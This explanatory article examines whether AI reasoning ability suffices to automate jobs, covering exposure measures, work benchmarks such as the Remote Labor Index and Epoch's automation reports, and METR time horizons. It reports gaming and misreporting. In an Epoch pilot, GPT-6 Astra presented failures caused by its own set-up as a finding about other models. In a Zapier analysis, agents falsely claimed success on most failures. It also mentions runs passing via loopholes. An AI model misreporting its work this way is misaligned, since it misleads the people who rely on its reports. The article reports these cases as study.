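# Why reasoning ability alone does not automate the economy, and whether forecasters underestimate what is missing

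## Reasoning, tasks and jobs: the argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become very good at reasoning, which means working from stated information to a conclusion, as in a mathematical proof, a coding puzzle or an exam. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether this ability is enough to automate ordinary paid work. Some argue that it is not, because jobs also require learning from experience, using software, keeping a project on course for weeks and working inside an organisation. On this view, people who forecast AI's economic effects from its performance on hard problems underestimate these other requirements.

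In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said that November that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settles one of them by proving that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. Patel's remark is slightly imprecise about which model did what. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a piece also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

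Mathematics suits reinforcement learning, the method companies use to train these systems. The system tries many approaches and gets a signal when one works, so the method needs a clear test of success. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) describes the technique as ideal for mathematics but difficult to perfect in fields such as creative writing, where right and wrong are hard to define. Even within mathematics, Patel (2026) concedes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, progress has gone furthest where checking is easiest, such as in finding counterexamples, and much less far in building new theories. Editing a video interview has no such test, because whether a cut works depends on the audience and the person paying for it.

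### Tasks and jobs

A task is one unit of work with an output, such as drafting a contract clause or trimming a clip to length. A job, or occupation, is a bundle of tasks, usually dependent on each other, for which one person is responsible. The US Department of Labor sponsors a database, O\*NET, that describes almost a thousand occupations in this way. One of its entries, O\*NET OnLine's *Film and Video Editors*, lists 22 tasks. Sorted roughly by what each one mostly requires, they look like this:

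| What the task mostly requires | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a text, a plan or numbers | 4 | Studying the script; checking time codes; programming graphic effects |
| Watching and listening, then judging | 4 | Reviewing footage; choosing the most effective shots |
| Operating editing software and equipment | 8 | Trimming segments; cutting between camera angles; piecing together a soundtrack |
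| Working with other people | 6 | Conferring with producers; holding screenings; supervising other editing staff |

Another person might sort the items differently, since cutting a scene takes visual judgment, software skills and a sense of the story at once. But reasoning in the narrow sense would still cover a minority of the list. According to the entry, every editor in the survey uses email daily, and 92% have face-to-face discussions daily. People in comparable occupations usually need several years of experience or training.

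Some of what a good editor does is not on any task list. Patel (2025) describes how the podcast's editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience responds to and what material excites Patel. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that an isolated list of tasks leaves out "the connective tissue between items", including tacit knowledge, relationships and the flow of work from one step to the next. If they are right, a machine that passed a separate test on each of the 22 tasks might still be a poor editor.

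Full automation of a job means that machines do every task in it to the required standard, with no person completing or correcting the work. If software did 21 of the editor's tasks but a person still had to work with the producer to fix the result, the job would have changed a great deal but would not be fully automated. Economy-wide automation means full automation of nearly all jobs, including physical ones. Many forecasts are about something narrower, the full automation of remote work, meaning work a person can do entirely through a computer.

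### Capability, use and replacement

Debates about AI and employment often confuse three claims: that an AI system can do a task in a test, that people use it for that task at work, and that it has replaced the person who used to do the task. Each can be true without the next. Patel reported that in June 2025 Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well. Patel still hired a person to do it, because the model could not improve over time or learn the preferences of the person it worked for. By then Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast, and rated the models five out of ten on those tasks. Models have improved a lot since, but in November 2026 Patel described the same gap between doing a task and holding the job.

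The most widely cited figures on AI and jobs measure only what AI can do. In 2023 a team led from OpenAI estimated the exposure of US occupations, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with or do. The team counted a task as exposed if a language-model tool would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. On that measure, Lund and colleagues report, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. These figures don't measure how many people had adopted such a tool or lost work to it. They also depend on the grader. When other researchers repeated the exercise using three newer models as graders, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

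Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *AI and jobs* and similarly concluded that exposure measures assess whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is. The review also found that more than 70% of the experimental studies tested simple tasks. It classed a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four dimensions: required knowledge, clarity of goal, dependence on other tasks and dependence on context. The experiments therefore provide only weak evidence about the ambiguous, interdependent work that makes up many professional jobs.

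AI may be used in a job without replacing the worker, because the job's tasks can be hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either assist with one or take it over. When the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes one over and the worker does only the other. People can then lose work if demand for the product does not grow much as it becomes cheaper. When separation is too costly (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker stays. According to Princeton's summary of a 2026 talk by Garicano, tasks can be hard to separate when they must be done in step, when knowledge from one helps with another, or when an employer can measure only their joint result. The talk used radiology as its example. The computer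 scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, partly because the job also includes talking to patients, consulting with surgeons and deciding hard cases.

Removing the same tasks from two jobs can have opposite effects on wages. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a finding by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both once spent much of their time spotting discrepancies and doing large-scale arithmetic, until computers took over those tasks. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. The difference came from the work that remained, which an exposure score would not have measured.

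The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of dependent steps, and finds that the share of steps exposed to AI can then be a misleading guide to what happens to an occupation. Suppose AI can mark, trim and assemble clips. If those steps follow one another, the editor can hand over all three and check the result once. If each falls between two steps that only the editor can do, the editor has to hand over and check the work three times, which may take more time than the AI saves.

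### How much work there is to automate

Forecasts about remote work concern less than half of US wages. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages because they tend to pay more. Using the O\*NET surveys, they excluded any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions, for example that most respondents work outdoors every day or that handling and moving objects is very important to the job. Nearly all computing jobs remained, but almost none in construction, food preparation or transport.

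The other 54% of the wage bill therefore lies outside remote work. Much of it pays for jobs that require physical skill, which has often been harder to automate than reasoning (Moravec's paradox). Even automating all remote work would leave these jobs for robots or people to do.

The 46% figure is only a rough proxy for what software can do, because it measures where people can work. Dingel and Neiman call their estimate of feasible home working an upper bound, since they excluded only jobs with features that clearly rule it out. They counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying teachers would lower the 37% share of jobs by about six percentage points. But the method also sorts whole jobs, so it counts a nurse's records and a builder's invoices as non-remote work even though AI might handle them.

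The 46% share of wages earned in jobs that people can do at home is also a poor guide to output. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned that these jobs and the ones people cannot do at home are probably complementary, meaning that each is worth more when the other gets done. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little without builders. Automating the jobs that earn 46% of wages would therefore not add a matching amount to output.

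Still, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) used the 46% figure to put US wages for remote work at about $7.4 trillion a year. The worldwide estimate was roughly $20 trillion, after allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in most other countries. Much of the disagreement about AI and the economy concerns how quickly AI can take over this much work, and how much the work that can't be done remotely would slow things down.

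### The four premises

The argument that reasoning alone will not automate the economy soon, and that forecasters tend to miss this, rests on four premises, each of which can be tested against evidence.

1. *Jobs need abilities other than reasoning.* A system that was strong only in reasoning and still did whole jobs to the standard employers expect would refute this.
2. *These abilities do not arrive automatically as reasoning improves.* Models that gained in long projects, on-the-job learning and software use as fast as they gained in reasoning, with no separate effort by their developers, would refute this.
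3. *The missing abilities hold back the output of the rest.* Output that grew in proportion to the tasks AI had taken over, with no hold-up at the tasks left to people, would refute this.
4. *Forecasters give all this too little weight.* A record of forecasts that were accurate about AI's effects on work, or too cautious, would refute this.

The first two premises are about AI systems, the third is about the economy, and the fourth is about forecasters. Economists study the third with models of bottleneck tasks. Someone can accept some premises and reject others. If the third is wrong, for instance, AI could have huge economic effects even while it is unable to do many jobs in full. Even if the first three are right, the fourth may be wrong, because forecasters may already have allowed for the gap.

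Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, clearly stated the fourth premise in 2025. Erdil argued that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so people who expect this automation soon are extrapolating how intelligent or impressive the systems seem. Nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote jobs.

The sharpest replies to Patel's 2025 essay concerned the second premise. Patel argued that models lack the human ability to keep learning on the job and saw no obvious way to add it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and have lower sample efficiency (how much a learner improves from each example or piece of feedback), but that these are differences of degree and AI systems are improving on both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario,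 expected flexible learning to arrive years earlier than it otherwise would because AI would speed up AI research.

Patel has since moved towards Kokotajlo's view but still accepts the first premise. In November 2026 Patel still called it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasoned that AI research, like mathematics, consists largely of problems with checkable answers, so systems with narrow strengths might build successors without the same gaps. Informed people still disagree widely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published two weeks later, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

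## Results when AI is given whole pieces of real work

Since 2025, several organisations have run tests that bear on the first premise, that jobs need abilities other than reasoning. They give an AI system a complete assignment, with a brief and the files a person would need, and compare the result with a professional's work or with what an employer would accept.

In February 2026, the best AI score was 4% on one test of whole pieces of real work and 74% on another. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. In October, Epoch AI added the Epoch Automation Reports, a test built from its own staff's work.

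| Test | Who set the tasks | Average time people need | Grading | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly freelancers, who supplied projects they had done for clients | 29 hours | People compare the AI's work with the professional's | Share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations, for OpenAI | 7 hours | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | Share of tasks on which the AI's work wins or ties |
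| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, for the company Mercor | 2 hours | A language model checks the answer against a list of criteria | How well the answers meet the criteria |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI, from work its staff do regularly | Varies by task | Epoch applies the criteria it uses for its employees | Average share of criteria met; at 100%, Epoch could hand the task over |

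### How the tests work

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mainly from work that clients had already paid for (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, the index had 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources. Each project has a brief, input files and the finished work that a professional delivered. The AI system gets the brief and the files and has to produce its own version of the work.

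One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, took 30 hours. A few very large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $630, while the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika and colleagues found that these completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

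The index is less representative in the kinds of work it includes, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, because judges can't easily assess it in a web browser. Leaving out work with other people probably makes the index easier for AI, while leaving out back-end programming probably makes it harder. The remaining work is mostly design, video, audio, architecture and similar work with a visible or audible product.

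Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project against a detailed checklist. They dropped this method because work could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Judges now compare the AI's work with the brief and the professional's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, although high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work fails.

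GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. OpenAI picked 44 occupations whose work is largely digital from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a government service representative must answer an email about a retirement savings plan. Judges choose between the AI's work and a professional's, or call it a tie.

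More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still to come. A newer model can look up what happened, so part of any improvement on such tasks may come from hindsight.

APEX-Agents covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, but its tasks include irrelevant files, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the system only what it needs. In one APEX task, the system has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and the folder it receives also holds files about an unrelated client and about privacy laws elsewhere. Mercor's experts used language models to make the APEX tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not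 tell how different this had made the tasks from ordinary professional work.

### How the scores have moved

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.17%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported Fable 5's result as 16.1%, the figure first published. Out of 240 projects, the best system went from about 6 acceptable ones to about 38 in nine months. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than these models, so the July figures may well understate what AI can do now.

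Even so, Fable 5 failed on about five in six projects, and some of the failures are easy to miss. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would have rejected all three Fable 5 deliverables it showed as examples.

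The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If the model had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950, compared with an average of about $630 for the professionals' work. The $950 is an upper limit on the computing cost, because the Center chose a budget that most projects would not use up, and the price of AI models tends to fall. But it leaves out the cost of having someone sort the acceptable work from the rest.

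GDPval scores were far higher. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%. Several generations of models have followed, so the best current system would probably do better. Of the three tests Brand and Burnham reviewed, they already considered GDPval the closest to saturation, the point where scores are too high to distinguish one good model from another.

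APEX-Agents scores seem to have risen fastest, but the figures aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30% in February 2026. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, with margins of error of about five points. By then Mercor had moved to version 1.1 of the test, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks or the scoring.

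Brand and Burnham suggest two reasons why models of the same generation got 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index: the Remote Labor Index projects take people longer, and AI systems are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The second reason probably matters more, because when the Center for AI Safety sorted projects by how long they took a professional, the systems' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its output is usually a document or a spreadsheet. Many jobs combine the kinds of work in the two benchmarks, so neither score represents remote work as a whole.

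### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The Epoch Automation Reports are much smaller than the other tests, but they come closest to the situation of an employee. They grew out of a February 2026 experiment by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. Ho picked three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done, with a bias towards Ho's own work, and tried to get the best AI agents to do them. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

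In the larger study, which followed in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

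In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But the paper reports that Epoch would have rejected every output, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. Given many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information to be clear, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one.

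In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test some other AI models. It set a limit on how many tokens (small chunks of text) each could use, but the limit was so low that the models could not return any answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

It is debatable whether this was a failure of reasoning. A mathematics problem usually contains the relevant facts, but here the crucial fact was a mistake in the experiment that nothing in the instructions pointed to. A good researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would suspect the equipment before drawing conclusions about the subject. That habit usually comes from having run experiments that went wrong, which supports the view that jobs need something beyond the ability to solve stated problems. But a stronger reasoner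 might have caught the mistake without that experience, so this one example can't settle the question.

Epoch also removed the task of making a basic chart from its test, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a small example of an employer handing over a task once AI does it well enough, which the other scores are only indirect evidence of.

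But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average, now 65%, could stay well short of 100% while AI takes over more of the staff's work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better measure of progress than the average. The study is also small and covers a single organisation whose staff work mostly on research and data. It concludes only that current models can't replace workers "at least not at Epoch."

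In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, a large gain in a few weeks over the 166 that Fable 5.1 scored in October.

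OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes a more favourable claim about similar work. It describes significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks, citing a computer-use test in which the model scored higher than its predecessor in about half the time. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because a system can get faster and better at operating a computer and still produce work that an employer sends back.

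### Why 65% of the criteria can mean no finished work

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as about two-thirds of the way to automation, because the criteria a model meets may be the easier ones. In their tests, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder job of turning one into an experiment that someone could carry out. The remaining 35% could take much longer to achieve than the first 65% did.

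Another reason is that most work has several requirements and is unacceptable if it misses an important one. Suppose a client rejects a report unless it meets all ten requirements. A system that meets each requirement 65% of the time, independently of the others, would produce an acceptable report about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Real requirements vary in importance and failures tend to occur together, so these numbers only illustrate how a system can meet most requirements and still rarely produce a report the client would accept.

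In a test from the data company Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna plans to sell a condominium and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly found that Anna would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on either date. But it did not mention that, having moved out in August 2024, Anna would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. A later sale could lose Anna the tax break, which covers up to $250,000 of gains. This answer might get most of the marks on a checklist, but a tax adviser who left out the deadline would have done the job badly.

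Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, applies this strict standard in its own test. According to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a task counts only if it passes every check, and the company uses partial credit only for diagnosis. In one analysis, false reports of success accompanied 72% of failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by a Gemini model. Someone therefore has to check even the successful work, because the agent's own report doesn't reliably distinguish it from the failures.

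Improvements in a model can have little economic effect for a long time and then a large one. While a person still has to find and fix mistakes in the output, AI saves at most part of that person's time. Once the output is reliable enough to use without correction, the person can stop doing the task. Hong and colleagues expect AI to pass this threshold on more and more tasks, and its economic impact to become much larger as it does. On this view, the modest effects of a system that scores 65% are a poor guide to the effects of one that scores 100%.

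How sudden the change would be depends on how tasks are spread out below the threshold. If many are just short of it, a modest improvement in the models could push them over at once. If they are spread evenly, or if the last few criteria are much harder than the rest, employers would hand over tasks a few at a time. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to expect fast change, since the rate almost doubled from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Epoch's November result suggests slower change. Neither test reports how much of the unfinished work was close to acceptable, which is what a forecaster would most want to know.

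### Weak set-ups and tidy tasks

Critics of these tests have argued both that they understate AI's abilities and that they exaggerate how close it is to doing a job.

These tests may understate what AI can do because of their scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Brand and Burnham found weaknesses in all three set-ups they reviewed. In early runs of the Remote Labor Index, the systems had one hour in total for projects that took people an average of 29 hours, and little of the relevant software came preinstalled. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers used, so the models had to use less capable free alternatives. In another version, the models relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. The APEX-Agents scaffold gave models 79 tools, many of which duplicated standard software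 the models could already use. Brand and Burnham suspected that a simple coding tool would have worked better.

Later tests on the Remote Labor Index partly check this objection. The team extended the time limit and installed more software before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. By July 2026, each project could run for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and with a powerful graphics chip when needed. The models ran in the commercial coding tools that developers use, and could also see the screen and click. A second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

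The models and the scaffold changed together, so the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% can't be divided exactly between them. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Its dollar budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more per token, so most of the gap between the two is probably due to the model. The objection was right about the early scores, but better scaffolds have not come close to removing the shortfall.

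Outsiders also can't fully check these results. Epoch AI's benchmark directory labels its *Remote Labor Index* entry "Not enough info." Only 10 of the 240 projects are public, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but means that few people can inspect the rest. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the judges in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare work, including whether they think like a paying customer or judge by surface quality.

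These results may exaggerate how much work AI can automate, because the tasks are so self-contained that even a perfect score would not show full automation. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a system receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually go back and forth with a client or manager to find out what is wanted, then revise in response to comments. Workers must also consider their company's policies and strategy, which these tasks leave out. Mazeika and colleagues removed projects that required human interaction from the Remote Labor Index, so it can't measure how well AI handles such interaction.

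Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change how professionals work without replacing them. They compare this with the change in programming, where people now hand much of the coding to AI and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

The tests may also be harder than real work in one respect, because the AI system gets only one attempt. If it misreads the brief, it fails, whereas a freelancer can usually ask what the client wants and correct a misunderstanding after the first draft. Some of the rejected work might have become acceptable after a round of comments, although this would take a person's time and so would not count as full automation.

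The objection is strongest against GDPval, where models already do well on clearly defined assignments. It is weaker against the Remote Labor Index, because real freelance projects also come with little background and AI systems still fail most of them. The Epoch Automation Reports partly address it by giving models a new employee's background and workspace, but models still get only one attempt at each task, without feedback. An Epoch employee would also have weeks or months to learn what colleagues expect.

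## Long tasks and reliability

A task can be hard without being long. A competition math problem may defeat most people, but its statement is complete, and someone who sees the idea can write out the answer in an hour. A long task can be demanding even if a competent professional would find no single step difficult, because the steps depend on each other and the worker has to get from one to the next without help. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over hours, days or weeks, and to recover from mistakes on the way.

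In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judges whether work is long in this sense by asking whether many people could do it in parallel. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

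Someone doing a long task has to remember its purpose while solving smaller problems. A video editor may spend a day repairing the sound in one scene but must still deliver a film of the agreed length. The editor also has to decide what to do next, whereas exam candidates are told which questions to answer.

Mistakes are harder to fix too, because a wrong choice in the first hour may not cause trouble until the twentieth. The worker then has to suspect the earlier mistake, find it and redo whatever depended on it. AI agents do this poorly by default. On the Remote Labor Index, the test made of freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely looked at it critically, so it added a second agent as a critic.

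The instructions for a long task may also be unclear. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

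### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and estimates it in four steps.

1. METR times people on each task. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses an expert's estimate.
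2. It runs the AI agent six times on each task. A program scores most of the results, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a loophole.
3. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve gives a task of length *t* a success rate of 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95% success only on tasks of under four minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about half a minute.

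The half-minute figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. Even so, the headline number depends heavily on using a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from someone working unsupervised.

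The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The software trend and its limits

The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

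METR then added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

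The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) has also cautioned that its measurement of a model's horizon can depend heavily on how it counts runs that break a task's rules.

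Some doublings of task length are also harder for AI than others. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

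METR cautions that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained, with success criteria a program can check. It also notes that the people it times don't know the project, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the code might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

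Some of the tasks METR added in November have no automatic check, and models look weaker on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to remain hard to establish.

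Evidence from everyday use supports this. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, in September 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully at OpenAI had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives newer figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

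A 46% success rate on tasks of that length puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at roughly two to four hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The gap is at least tenfold, though the models and kinds of work may not match exactly.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at 80% success. Naam estimated METR horizons for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The 80% comparison is fragile, however, because employees sometimes assign work that can't be done as stated. If a fifth of the assignments were like that, even a perfect agent could not get above 80%. The gap at 50% is less sensitive to this problem and is still large.

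### The arithmetic of errors

Long tasks are harder partly because more steps can go wrong, just as a report with ten requirements is hard to get fully right. If a project has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the project, the project succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
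| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A worker who gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step project 37% of the time, and one who gets 99.9% right will finish it 90% of the time. A project ten times longer requires an error rate ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

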